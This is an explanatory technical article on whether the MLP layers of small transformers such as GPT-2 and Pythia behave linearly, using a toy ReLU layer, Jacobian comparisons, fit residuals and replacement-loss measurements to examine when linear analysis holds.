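# Nonlinear regimes in the MLP layers of small transformers, and when linear analysis of them holds

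## What does an MLP layer compute, and what would make it linear?

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the next one. A transformer contains a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, processes each position separately and holds about two-thirds of the block's parameters.

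An MLP layer would be much easier to interpret if it were linear, meaning that its output was a matrix times its input plus a constant. Mathematicians call such a map affine, but interpretability researchers mostly call it linear. The layer is not linear, but recent work on GPT-2 and on Pythia, a family of open models built for research, suggests that it is close to linear on most tokens and far from linear on a few. Whether a linear analysis is sound therefore depends on the tokens and on the definition of "linear", which varies.

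### The residual stream and the layer

Each token position has its own vector, the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small. An attention layer uses the vectors at the current and earlier positions, while the MLP layer uses only the current one (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). Both layers add their output to the current position's vector. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), the residual stream is so named because layers add to their input instead of replacing it.

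Before the residual vector enters a layer, GPT-2 normalises it by subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and offset. The division is nonlinear, as Golden (2025) points out in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. For example, doubling the residual vector leaves the normalised vector unchanged. Whether the MLP layer is linear can therefore depend on whether its input is taken before or after normalisation. Below, x is the vector after normalisation, which is also the input that Balogh (2026) uses in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* for linear fits to GPT-2 and Pythia. In GPT-2, the MLP layer receives the residual stream after the same block's attention layer has added to it, while Pythia runs the two layers in parallel, which matters when comparing the two families.

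The MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out·σ(W_in·x + b_in) + b_out.

In GPT-2 Small, the MLP layer multiplies its 768-dimensional input x by W_in and adds a bias b_in, which gives 3,072 values z, one per neuron. The activation function σ acts on each value separately, then W_out and a second bias b_out map the results back to 768 dimensions. Without σ, the layer would be a single linear map with matrix W_out·W_in, plus the constant W_out·b_in + b_out. Any nonlinearity between x and the layer's output therefore comes from σ.

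### GELU and the Jacobian

GPT-2's activation function is the GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) defined in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* as GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. They arrived at it by averaging the output of a random switch that lets z through with probability Φ(z) and otherwise gives zero. The switch is nearly always off when z is strongly negative and nearly always on when z is strongly positive. GELU gives −0.004 at z = −3 and 2.996 at z = 3, while ReLU, the simpler function that GELU smooths, gives 0 and 3.

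The slope of GELU is Φ(z) + z·φ(z), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function and φ is the normal density. The slope stays near 0 when z is well below zero and near 1 when z is well above it, so GELU is nearly linear in those two ranges and bends between them. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) locates the turning points of the slope at ±√2. The slope reaches its minimum of −0.13 near z = −1.41, rises through 0.5 at zero to its maximum of 1.13 near z = 1.41, and then falls towards 1. It is therefore not exactly constant in either range, and a neuron can count as active well before it reaches the upper one. In a study of GPT-2 Small, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) counts a neuron as firing when its output after GELU exceeds 0.1, which happens from about z = 0.18, where the slope is only 0.64.

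These slopes decide how the layer responds to a small change δ in its input. The change shifts the neurons' z values by W_in·δ. Each neuron multiplies its shift by its own slope, and W_out maps the results to the output. The matrix that does all this at once is the Jacobian:

J(x) = W_out·diag(σ'(W_in·x + b_in))·W_in,

where diag(…) has the neurons' slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training fixes the weights, so J varies with x only through the slopes.

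J(x) is also a sum of 3,072 matrices, one per neuron. Each is the outer product of the neuron's output and input weights, scaled by the neuron's current slope. Two inputs have nearly the same Jacobian if they leave each neuron in the same flat range. When a neuron crosses from one range to the other, its matrix enters the sum or drops out. The size of the effect depends on the weights, and the effects of many crossings can partly cancel, so the number of crossings is on its own a poor guide to how much the Jacobian has changed.

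### Linear pieces

With ReLU, the slope is either 0 or 1, so the layer is exactly piecewise linear. Each neuron divides the input space along the flat boundary where its z equals zero. Together, these boundaries cut the space into regions, and the layer is one linear map within each region. Balestriero and Baraniuk built a theory of deep networks on this fact in *Mad Max* (2018), borrowing the word "spline" for a function made of such pieces. The function is linear overall only if there is a single region. The regions are convex polytopes, which have flat sides and no dents. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves this by showing that a fixed pattern of neurons on and off amounts to a list of linear inequalities on the input.

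With 3,072 neurons there are up to 2^3072 patterns, a number with more than 900 digits. Many are geometrically impossible, but any sample of text would reach only a small fraction of the rest. To be useful, a regime has to be coarser than a polytope. It is a set of inputs, spread across many polytopes, on which the layer follows roughly one map and outside which it follows another. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) gives a reason to expect such groupings. Two adjacent polytopes differ only in whether a single neuron is on, so their maps are similar unless that neuron has unusually large weights.

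Black and colleagues also recorded the on/off patterns of GPT-2 Small's MLP neurons over a sample of text and clustered tokens whose patterns differed in only a few neurons. Many clusters had a recognizable theme, such as "http" alongside "https" in early layers, or words for groups of patients in medical trials in later ones. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the themes rest on the researchers' own reading of examples, and tokens can share a theme without the layer applying a similar map to them.

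With GELU, the boundaries between regions are gradual. *From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) replaces the yes-or-no choice of region with a probability of belonging to each, which turns ReLU into z·sigmoid(z). GELU is similar, and Hendrycks and Gimpel approximate it as z·sigmoid(1.702z). Near a boundary, a GELU neuron therefore outputs a blend of "off" and "on", so the accuracy of the polytope picture depends on the share of neurons that are far from their boundaries.

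The distance from an input x to a neuron's boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, where w and b are the neuron's input weights and bias. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) counts how many boundaries cut through a small neighbourhood of a data point as it passes through the network. In Pythia-160M the count was about 2,480. Zeroing the six largest activations raised it to about 3,260, while zeroing six random ones raised it only to about 2,520. So a few extreme activations seem to keep tokens away from the boundaries.

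The proof that this must happen assumes ReLU and leaves out normalisation, a serious omission for GPT-2. Dividing by the standard deviation limits how large any entry of x can be before the learned rescaling, so increasing an activation cannot move a token indefinitely far from the MLP layer's boundaries.

### A toy layer

A layer with one input, one output and two ReLU neurons is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

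f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) + 10·ReLU(x − 4).

Both input weights are 1, the input offsets are 2 and −4, and the output weights are 1 and 10. The first neuron switches on at x = −2 and the second at x = 4. f is 0 below −2, x + 2 between −2 and 4, and 11x − 38 above 4. For example, f(3) = 5 and f(5) = 17. The Jacobian here is the slope, which is 0, 1 and 11 in the three intervals. If nearly all tokens fall between −2 and 4 and a rare one falls at 5, the toy layer has an ordinary regime and an exceptional one, and the second neuron is on only in the exceptional one.

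### Three claims that share the word "linear"

Calling an MLP layer linear can mean that one linear map fits it on all inputs. One can test this by fitting such a map, called a linear surrogate, by least squares over a sample of text and measuring its error. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) reports that linear surrogates for the feed-forward part of BERT, a transformer that encodes text instead of continuing it, left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained.

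The toy layer passes the test on the inputs −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, where the line x + 2 fits it exactly. When the input 5 is added, the best line becomes roughly 2.43x + 1.29. This line still accounts for 79% of the variance in the outputs, but the layer does not have a slope of 2.43 anywhere, and at x = 3 the line gives 8.6 where the layer gives 5.

The claim may instead be that the layer is nearly linear around each input, so that f(x + δ) is close to f(x) + J(x)·δ. This local linearisation is accurate for any smooth function if δ is small enough, so the claim means little without a stated distance. The toy layer's linearisation around x = 3 is exact up to x = 4, but at x = 5 it gives 7, while the layer gives 17.

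Golden's result concerns neither of these. GELU(z) is z times Φ(z), and one can hold the factor Φ(z) fixed at the value it takes for one particular input. Golden does this kind of freezing throughout a network, to the activation functions, the divisor in the normalisation and the attention weights, and what remains is linear. For Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the resulting matrices times the input reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. (The method relies on linear layers without offsets, which many open models have. GPT-2's layers do have them, so there a constant would be left over.)

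Golden calls this "locally linear" in the paper's title, but says explicitly that the match holds at the input itself and not in its neighbourhood. For a single GELU neuron, the frozen factor at z = 1 is 0.841. At z = 1.1, the frozen version gives 0.925, while the true value is 0.951 and the ordinary tangent at z = 1 gives 0.950.

It is also unsurprising that some matrix maps a given nonzero input x to the right output, since f(x)·xᵀ/‖x‖² always does. In the toy layer, the input 3 gives the output 5, so that matrix is 5/3, but we can't infer anything from this about the layer at x = 5. The rewriting is interesting only to the extent that the particular matrix we get by freezing is informative.

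If a single linear map fits a layer exactly on all inputs, the layer is also linear around each input. But a layer can be linear around each input without any single linear map fitting all of them, as the toy layer shows. An exact rewriting of the layer at one input isn't evidence for either kind of linearity.

### How a residual connection can make a layer look linear

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, reported near-perfect linearity between successive layers of GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models, with scores around 0.99. To calculate each score, they collected the residual-stream vectors before and after a block, centred each set and scaled it to unit size, found the linear map that best predicts the second set from the first, and subtracted the squared error from 1.

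But the vector after a block is the vector before it plus whatever the block added, so if the addition is small, the identity map already fits well. If the addition is a tenth the size of the resulting stream, the identity map's squared error is 1% of the stream's squared size, and the linearity score is at least 0.99 even if the addition is pure noise. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the blocks' contributions had a low norm, and that linearity fell markedly when they subtracted the incoming vector before scoring. Even that lower score doesn't measure the MLP layer alone, because a block also contains attention.

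The same effect can occur with the toy layer. If we shrink its output weights a hundredfold and add the input back, the sum x + 0.01·f(x) has slope 1.01 in the ordinary regime and 1.11 in the exceptional one. The layer's own slope still changes elevenfold, but the slope of the sum changes by only about 10%. That may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the next block's input, but the score is misleading for someone who wants to know what the MLP layer contributes, because it hides the change in the layer's slope.

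Razzhigaev and colleagues also noticed that the errors of the linear fit had a long tail in some layers of OPT-1.3B. They suggested that rare features on a few tokens triggered strongly nonlinear behaviour. This was a hypothesis based on the shape of the error distribution, but it is an early statement of the idea that MLP layers have regimes.

### Why researchers want linearity

Composing two linear maps gives another linear map, whose matrix is the product of the two matrices. If the layers were linear, a researcher could multiply the matrices across a stretch of the network to find how a vector at one end affects a vector at the other. Linear maps also preserve addition. Black and colleagues note the standard consequence that a linear system's action on a set of basis vectors determines its action on any input. Since the residual stream is a sum of contributions from earlier layers, the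 researcher could also compute the effect of each contribution separately and attribute it to its source.

Some parts of the transformer are linear. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) lists the step in attention that determines what a head passes on once its attention weights are set, and the final step that turns the last vector into scores for the next token. The MLP layer is not linear, and *How to Dissect a Muppet* identifies the feed-forward nonlinearity as the only obstacle in BERT to splitting a token's vector completely into a linear combination of its sources.

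The obstacle remains even though the layers add their outputs together. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* considers the effect of adding a vector to the stream partway up the network, a common way to steer a model. The later layers then receive different inputs and produce different outputs, mostly because of the MLP nonlinearity and the normalisation, so one cannot predict the result by adding the vector to the original sum. The essay recommends judging methods that assume linearity by how well they work, and no longer citing the architecture as support for them.

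Suppose the toy layer's input of 5 is the sum of 3 from one earlier layer and 2 from another. With no input, the output is f(0) = 2. The 3 alone raises it by 3, and the 2 alone raises it by 2. If these effects added, the output would be 7, but it is 17. The extra 10 comes from the neuron that switches on at x = 4, which neither contribution reaches by itself. The layer's arithmetic does not determine how to divide that 10 between them.

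## How can a change of regime be detected?

In the toy layer, the formula shows where each regime begins. Each of GPT-2's MLP layers has 3,072 neurons that switch in different places, so researchers have to infer regimes from the layer's outputs, neurons and Jacobians. Five measurements can help, but each can miss a change that another would detect.

### The fit residual

For a linear surrogate Ax + b, the fit residual at an input x is

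r(x) = MLP(x) − (Ax + b).

Researchers can use the residual's length, ‖r(x)‖, or its length relative to the output, ‖r(x)‖/‖MLP(x)‖. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh ranks GPT-2 Small's tokens by ‖r(x)‖ and compares the top 5% with the bottom 25%. A token can rank high just because the layer's output is large there. Comparisons between layers have the same problem. Balogh's mean residual rises from 8.2 in layer 1 to 44.1 in layer 11, but without the size of the outputs we can't tell whether the later layer is more nonlinear or only produces larger vectors. Dividing by the output's length corrects for this, but it makes a small error look large wherever the output is close to zero.

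Both versions also depend on the sample behind the surrogate. Here is the toy layer again, with the surrogate 2.43x + 1.29 fitted to all six inputs:

| Input | Output | Surrogate | Residual | Residual relative to output | Slope of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.14 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.29 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.71 | −0.71 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.14 | −2.14 | 0.54 | 1 |
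| 3 | 5 | 8.57 | −3.57 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 5 | 17 | 13.43 | 3.57 | 0.21 | 11 |

The residual at the exceptional input, 5, is no larger than at the ordinary input 3, and its relative residual is the smallest of the six. Least squares penalises large errors heavily, so a single distant point pulls the line towards itself. A surrogate fitted only to the five ordinary inputs is x + 2, the map of the lower regime. It predicts 7 at x = 5, where the output is 17, so the residual is 10 there and zero at the other five inputs.

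The problem is smaller when exceptional tokens are rare. With 20 copies of each ordinary input and a single copy of the exceptional input, the residual is 9.2 at x = 5 and at most 0.46 elsewhere. A regime that covers a tenth of all tokens is therefore harder to see in the residuals than one that covers a thousandth.

### The replacement loss

A large residual may not matter to the model's predictions. To find out, one can run the model twice, once with the MLP layer and once with the surrogate in its place, and compare the losses at each token:

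ΔL = L_surrogate − L_full,

where L is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Balogh uses this quantity in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium its median is 0.003, and its 95th percentile is 0.45. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.45 means that the probability of the correct token falls by about 36%.

A replacement loss near zero doesn't show that the layer is linear at that token, because the layer's output may hardly affect the next prediction, or later layers may compensate for the error. The output also reaches later positions through attention, so some of the increase in loss can appear at later tokens. If the surrogate replaces the layer at every position at once, the loss at one token includes the effects of replacements at earlier ones. The replacement loss can also be negative, when the model happens to predict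 better with the surrogate than with the layer.

Balogh's two GPT-2 preprints both use the name "delta" and the symbol δ, but for different quantities. δ is the fit residual in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* and the replacement loss in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, so a token with a high delta in one preprint need not have a high delta in the other.

### Which neurons fire

Neither measurement shows what changes inside the layer. For that, one can compare how often each neuron fires in two groups of tokens, say those with high and low fit residuals. With a_j for the output of neuron j after GELU, its firing-rate shift is

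P(a_j > 0.1 | high residual) − P(a_j > 0.1 | low residual).

Neurons with large shifts are candidates for the ones that separate the regimes. To see whether two of them work together, we can compare how often they fire on the same token with the rate we'd expect if they were independent:

P(i and j fire) / (P(i fires)·P(j fires)).

In layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, one neuron fires on 11.3% of tokens and another on 78.3%. If they were independent, they would fire together on 8.85% of tokens, or about 44,200 out of 500,000. Balogh counted 18,259, which is 0.41 times the expected number.

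Balogh also reports a "mutual exclusivity" of 95.7% for the pair, meaning that exactly one of the two neurons fires on 95.7% of the tokens where at least one does. Two independent neurons with the same firing rates would score 89%, so the high score is only weak evidence of a strict either-or switch. In a control experiment, Balogh drew 1,000 random groups of one rarely firing neuron and seven frequently firing ones, and 220 of them scored higher than the real group's average. The ratio to independence is a better guide because it corrects for how often each neuron fires.

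The threshold discards information about how far a neuron's slope has moved, and a firing rate does not reflect the size of the neuron's weights. Grouping samples by the complete on/off pattern, which Black and colleagues call a spline code, can produce groups too small to be useful. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counted the exact patterns in a two-layer transformer with 256 ReLU neurons in each MLP layer. Among 220,738 samples, it found 67,313 different patterns in the first layer and 145,834 in the second, so the second layer averaged fewer than two samples per pattern. Forming larger groups requires treating similar patterns as the same, which in turn requires some measure of which differences matter.

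### Comparing Jacobians

The Jacobian provides such a measure. Since it varies only through the neurons' slopes, the Jacobians at two inputs x and x′ differ by

J(x) − J(x′) = W_out·diag(σ′(z) − σ′(z′))·W_in,

where z and z′ are the neurons' values before GELU at the two inputs. The weights thus decide how much each change in slope counts.

The usual measure of a matrix's size is the Frobenius norm, ‖M‖_F, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It can be estimated without building the whole matrix. If v is a random vector with independent standard normal entries, the average of ‖Mv‖² is ‖M‖_F², because the average of vvᵀ is the identity matrix. To compute ‖Mv‖² for a difference of Jacobians, one multiplies v by W_in, scales each entry by that neuron's change in slope, applies W_out and squares the length of the result. Averaging over 200 random vectors estimates ‖M‖_F² with a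 standard error of at most 10% of its true value.

A token's Jacobian can then be compared with the mean Jacobian J̄ over a sample, by distance or by cosine:

distance = ‖J(x) − J̄‖_F / ‖J̄‖_F

cosine = ⟨J(x), J̄⟩ / (‖J(x)‖_F·‖J̄‖_F),

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The same random vectors give an estimate of this sum, as the average of (J(x)v)·(J̄v).

Singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches a set of perpendicular input directions, describe a Jacobian in more detail. The largest, called the spectral norm, is the most that the matrix stretches any direction, and the sum of their squares is ‖J‖_F². *Chaos in reason* (2026), a study of models that reason in steps, computes the feed-forward Jacobian at each token. It uses both the spectral norm and ‖J‖_F²/D, the average squared stretch of a random direction, where D is the number of entries in the input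 vector.

In the toy layer, the Jacobian is 1 at the ordinary inputs and 11 at x = 5, with a mean of 2.67. The ordinary inputs are therefore 1.67 from the mean and x = 5 is 8.33 from it, a much clearer separation than the fit residual gave. But the cosine is 1 at all six inputs because all the slopes are positive, so the cosine can't be used to detect a regime that differs only in scale. Norms and singular values can miss a change in direction, since two Jacobians can stretch by the same amounts in entirely different directions.

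The mean itself can be misleading. No input of the toy layer has a slope near 2.67, and with matrices the mismatch can go further. If half the Jacobians stretch one direction by 1 and flatten all others, and the other half do the same in a perpendicular direction with a perpendicular output, their mean stretches both directions by ½. It then has a smaller spectral norm and a higher rank than any of the Jacobians behind it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make the general point that an average Jacobian need not resemble any individual one. They illustrate it with singular values from four open language models, for Jacobians that run from the middle layer to the last. For a single direction v, they measure how consistent the responses are across contexts by a ratio that we can also apply to one MLP layer:

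‖average of J(x)v‖ / average of ‖J(x)v‖.

The ratio is 1 if every input produces a response in the same direction and falls towards 0 if the responses cancel. The ratio is 1 in the toy layer, so it does not detect the second regime, for the same reason as the cosine.

Comparing Jacobians also cannot distinguish regimes that have the same slope. Suppose we add a third neuron to the toy layer, with the term −10·ReLU(x − 6). Above x = 6 the slope is again 1, but the output is x + 22 instead of x + 2. The Jacobian is the same at x = 3 and x = 7, so detecting the change requires comparing the offset, f(x) − J(x)x, which is 2 at x = 3 and 22 at x = 7.

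### The error of a finite step

The last measurement tests the Jacobian's prediction for a step δ of realistic size:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x) − J(x)δ‖ / ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖.

For a step from 3 to 5 in the toy layer, the Jacobian predicts a rise of 2, but the actual rise is 12, so the error is 10/12, or 83%.

The gap arises because the change in the output exactly equals the average Jacobian along the straight path from x to x + δ, multiplied by δ. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 3 to 5 and 11 on the second half, which gives an average of 6 and a change of 12. A finite-step error therefore shows that the Jacobian changes somewhere along the path, but not whether the change is sudden or gradual. A step in a random direction may also miss a boundary that a step towards another real token would cross.

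*Polymorphism Is Rotation* tested the same idea on whole networks. It replaced the activations of individual components and compared the measured change in loss with two predictions. The prediction from the gradient at one point was mostly close to zero and often had the wrong sign. Averaging the gradient over 32 steps along the path gave nearly correct values, both in small models trained on nested brackets and in Pythia-70M. The curvature here could come from attention or the loss as well as the MLP layers, so the result is weak evidence about regimes in any one layer.

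### Two regimes or one long tail?

All five measurements can identify unusual tokens, but they could do so even if nonlinearity varied smoothly from token to token, without distinct regimes. Some tokens would still have the highest values, and the top 5% would still differ greatly from the bottom 25%. Balogh's replacement losses, with a median near zero and a few large values, would be consistent with either smooth variation or distinct regimes.

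Two separate humps in a histogram are better evidence of a change of regime than a long tail. They are most convincing when the histogram shows differences between Jacobians, because a perfectly linear layer has the same Jacobian everywhere. Such a layer can still produce two humps in the size of its output if the text contains two very different kinds of token.

One can also sort tokens into clusters, but an algorithm such as k-means returns the requested number of clusters whether or not the data have any, so the clusters need to be tested on held-out tokens. Since each regime should have its own linear map, the natural test is to fit a map to each cluster, assign the held-out tokens to clusters by their inputs alone, and check whether each cluster's map predicts the outputs for its new tokens better than the other maps do.

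Varying the number of clusters also helps distinguish separate linear regimes from a smooth curve. Two linear maps fit the toy layer exactly on the six inputs, so a third doesn't improve the fit. With a smooth curve such as x², every additional piece reduces the error, and on evenly spread inputs, doubling the number of equal pieces divides the squared error by about 16, so no number of pieces stands out.

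In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh clustered high-residual tokens from GPT-2 Small in five ways, fitted polynomials to the residuals in each cluster, and tested them on held-out tokens. The best cluster's cubic explained only 2.1% of the variance. This is evidence against smooth structure in the residuals, but a cubic in 50 dimensions can easily overfit, so its failure doesn't rule out a simpler linear map for each cluster. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh grouped the inputs to three layers of GPT-2 Medium into 20 clusters per layer and found none with consistently low or high replacement losses. That counts against regimes whose inputs all lie close together, but a regime could still lie on one side of a flat boundary and contain inputs that are far apart.

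### Controls

Some structure comes from the architecture and would appear without training. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis on the same network with random weights. When Balogh did this with GPT-2 Small, the relation between the selected neurons disappeared.

Anyone who picks the most striking of 3,072 neurons will find some pattern. A fair test compares those neurons with random ones that have similar firing rates, as Balogh did in 1,000 trials, and repeats the analysis at several firing thresholds. Balogh tried five, from 0.01 to 1.0.

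An apparent regime may also depend on the text used to detect it. Balogh resamples the same tokens 10,000 times, which shows how much a result depends on the particular tokens drawn, but all of them come from WikiText. Only a second corpus can show whether a regime belongs to the layer or to the kind of text. This is a demanding test. Even within WikiText, Balogh's list of tokens with high replacement losses on one part was of almost no use on another.

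### The rescaling objection

Comparing a trained MLP layer's Jacobian with that of an untrained layer is a weaker control than it seems. If training only shrank the layer's output by a constant factor, every entry of the Jacobian would shrink by the same factor, and fewer would exceed a fixed threshold. The trained Jacobian would look sparser even though the layer's calculation was unchanged apart from scale. This objection arose over Jacobian sparse autoencoders, a method that links interpretable features on either side of the layer, but it applies to any comparison of raw Jacobian sizes between models or layers.

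The obvious remedy is a scale-free measure, one that doesn't change when the whole matrix is multiplied by a constant. One such measure is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by their squared variance. It is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. Another is the sum of the entries' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is low in that case. Many small entries can dominate that denominator, so one could instead divide by the largest absolute value or by the L4 norm, which gives large entries more weight. The effective rank is also scale-free. It equals exp(−Σ p_k·log p_k), where p_k is the k-th squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values.

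These measures still depend on the choice of coordinates. If we change the input coordinates from x to Ax and the output coordinates from y to By, for invertible matrices A and B, the Jacobian J becomes B·J·A⁻¹. Suppose a layer's Jacobian is the 2×2 identity matrix. The sum of its absolute entries divided by the square root of the sum of their squares is 2/√2, or about 1.41. If we measure the first output in units a tenth as large, the diagonal entries become 10 and 1 and the ratio falls to about 1.09, so the Jacobian looks sparser even though only the units have changed.

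The objection is less serious when we compare tokens within one layer, because they share the same weights and coordinates, and any constant factor cancels from the relative distance. But a plain Frobenius norm still counts every input direction equally, including directions in which real inputs hardly vary. Drawing the random vectors from a distribution with the same covariance as the layer's real inputs corrects this. It also makes the result independent of the input coordinates, though the result still depends on the choice of output coordinates.

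### What researchers have measured in trained models

The closest published measurement of GPT-2's MLP Jacobians comes from a preliminary workshop paper, Vo and Tong's *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers*. They computed separate Jacobians for the attention and MLP layers at the last token of sentences from Tiny Shakespeare. Over 600 samples, the largest singular values were high in the first and last layers and typically 15 to 45 in the layers between them. Vo and Tong also computed the ratio of the second singular value to the first, found it higher for attention, and concluded that attention concentrates its effect in fewer directions. By their formula, a higher ratio means that the second direction is closer in strength to the first, so their conclusion appears to be backwards.

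Vo and Tong take derivatives with respect to the residual stream before normalisation. Because of the normalisation, doubling the residual vector halves this Jacobian, even though the MLP layer's weights and slopes stay the same. Differences in the Jacobian between layers can therefore partly reflect the size of the residual stream.

GPT-2 and Pythia differ considerably in a comparison of whole blocks, which include attention. *No Free Swap* (2026) estimated spectral norms on ten prompts per layer:

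| Block | GPT-2 Medium: mean (range) | Pythia-410M: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.71 (14.91–20.18) | 14.95 (12.47–18.60) |
| 3 | 1.46 (0.84–2.20) | 4.58 (3.54–5.80) |
| 12 | 1.00 (0.86–1.13) | 1.05 (0.97–1.26) |
| 20 | 0.75 (0.62–0.91) | 4.51 (3.42–9.52) |
| 23 | 2.18 (1.94–2.35) | 12.31 (9.95–17.36) |

In Pythia's block 20, the norm varied almost threefold between prompts, so the response depends on the input. But ten prompts are too few to distinguish a second regime from ordinary variation.

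The absolute values may also be too low. *No Free Swap* estimated them by power iteration with finite differences, which repeatedly applies the Jacobian to a vector. Unless the procedure also applies the transposed Jacobian, it tends towards the largest eigenvalue, which can be far below the largest singular value.

That gap can be large in trained transformers. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed exact block Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. In the early layers of Llama, the directions that a block stretched most had almost no overlap with the directions in which it wrote the result. In late layers the overlap rose to about 0.7, on a scale where 1 means a symmetric matrix. Without the residual connection, however, the overlap stayed below about 0.2 at every depth, so most of the apparent symmetry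 came from copying the input forward.

They also give an example of a contrast with untrained weights that survives the rescaling objection. The effective rank of the Jacobian across all of OLMo's blocks was about 326 before training and about 42 after it, and no constant factor could produce that change. (Their "regimes" are ranges of layers, not sets of inputs.)

Comparisons between tokens are rarer. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, asked whether the Jacobians at different tokens act along the same directions. They took the top K singular vectors of one Jacobian, with output directions U′ and input directions V′, and used them to transform another:

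A = U′ᵀ·J·V′.

If the two Jacobians share these directions, A is diagonal. The relative size of its off-diagonal part, ‖A − Diag(A)‖_F/‖A‖_F, measures how far they are from alignment. Aubry and colleagues found clear alignment between tokens in trained models and none in untrained ones. Alignment across depth grew during the training of Pythia 1B, 6.9B and 12B.

This evidence does not rule out separate regimes, although tokens in different regimes should have different Jacobians. It covers only the strongest directions of whole blocks. The singular values can also differ by any amount when A is diagonal, so the toy layer's slopes of 1 and 11 would count as perfectly aligned.

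Two searches of the preprint literature found no study that clusters tokens by the Jacobian of an MLP layer, though a broader search might find one. The closest study they found is *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), which clusters tokens by susceptibility, a measure of how parts of a model respond to a small change in the data. One cluster contains the letters h, u, y, o and w used as variables after a multiplication sign, and another contains several forms of closing quotation mark. These clusters suggest that a model treats tokens with the same role alike, but not that an MLP layer applies the same linear map to them.

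## How much of an MLP layer can one linear map replace?

More researchers have replaced MLP layers with linear maps than have compared the layers' Jacobians. Balogh's *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* has the widest set of measurements, covering six models with 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each MLP layer, Balogh recorded inputs and outputs at 10,000 tokens of WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, and fitted a linear map by ridge regression (least squares with a small penalty on large weights). Balogh then replaced that one layer with the linear map at every position and left the rest of the model unchanged.

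The table gives the change in perplexity on other tokens from the same corpus. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better. A 2% rise means an average replacement loss of about 0.02. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (345M) | 23 of 24 | layer 8: +1.6% | layer 23: +12.3% |
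| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 36 of 36 | layer 5: +0.38% | layer 31: +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | layer 5: +8.6% | layer 2: +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | layer 12: +3.1% | layer 6: +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | layer 6: +7.4% | layer 2: +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | layer 10: +1.9% | layer 0: +513.2% |

Replacing a single MLP layer with a linear map degrades performance by 1.6% to 2.5% for layers 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium, and by less than 4% for layers 7 to 15 of Pythia-2.8B. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers below 4%, but the table shows none for Pythia-160M or Pythia-1B, though few of their layers were tested. Balogh also calls the first layer of GPT-2 Medium catastrophic, but the tests of that model start at layer 1 and so leave out the first layer, layer 0.

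A surrogate that raises perplexity by 2% could be missing a good part of what the layer contributes, because removing a layer altogether may not raise perplexity much more. In *No Free Swap*, deleting one whole block of GPT-2 Medium, including attention, raised perplexity by only 5.1 to 6.5%, though the comparison is rough because the evaluation was different. A useful control would replace the layer with its average output, a constant, but Balogh does not report one.

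These increases are also upper limits, since a better linear map may exist. Least squares finds the map with the smallest squared error in the layer's output, which may not be the map that gives the best text predictions. The sample is also small, with about four tokens for each of Pythia-2.8B's 2,560 input dimensions and ten per dimension for GPT-2 Medium. By the usual formula for least squares, estimation error adds roughly a third to the squared error for Pythia-2.8B and a ninth for GPT-2 Medium. That may make Pythia-2.8B look somewhat less linear than it is, but it can't explain a rise of 513%.

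### A small average and a long tail

At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLP with a linear map raises the loss by a median of only 0.003 per token, but by at least 0.45 on each of the 5% of tokens affected most. Together, these tokens add at least 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225 to the average loss, which corresponds to a 2.3% rise in perplexity. Replacing one layer in this part of the model raises perplexity by about that much in total, so the small increases and decreases in loss on the other 95% of tokens must nearly cancel.

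The same 2.3% would result if every token lost a little over 2% of its probability. How the loss is spread across tokens may not matter to someone who only wants to compress the model, but it matters to someone explaining a particular prediction, because the surrogate may be nearly perfect there or may remove more than a third of the correct token's probability.

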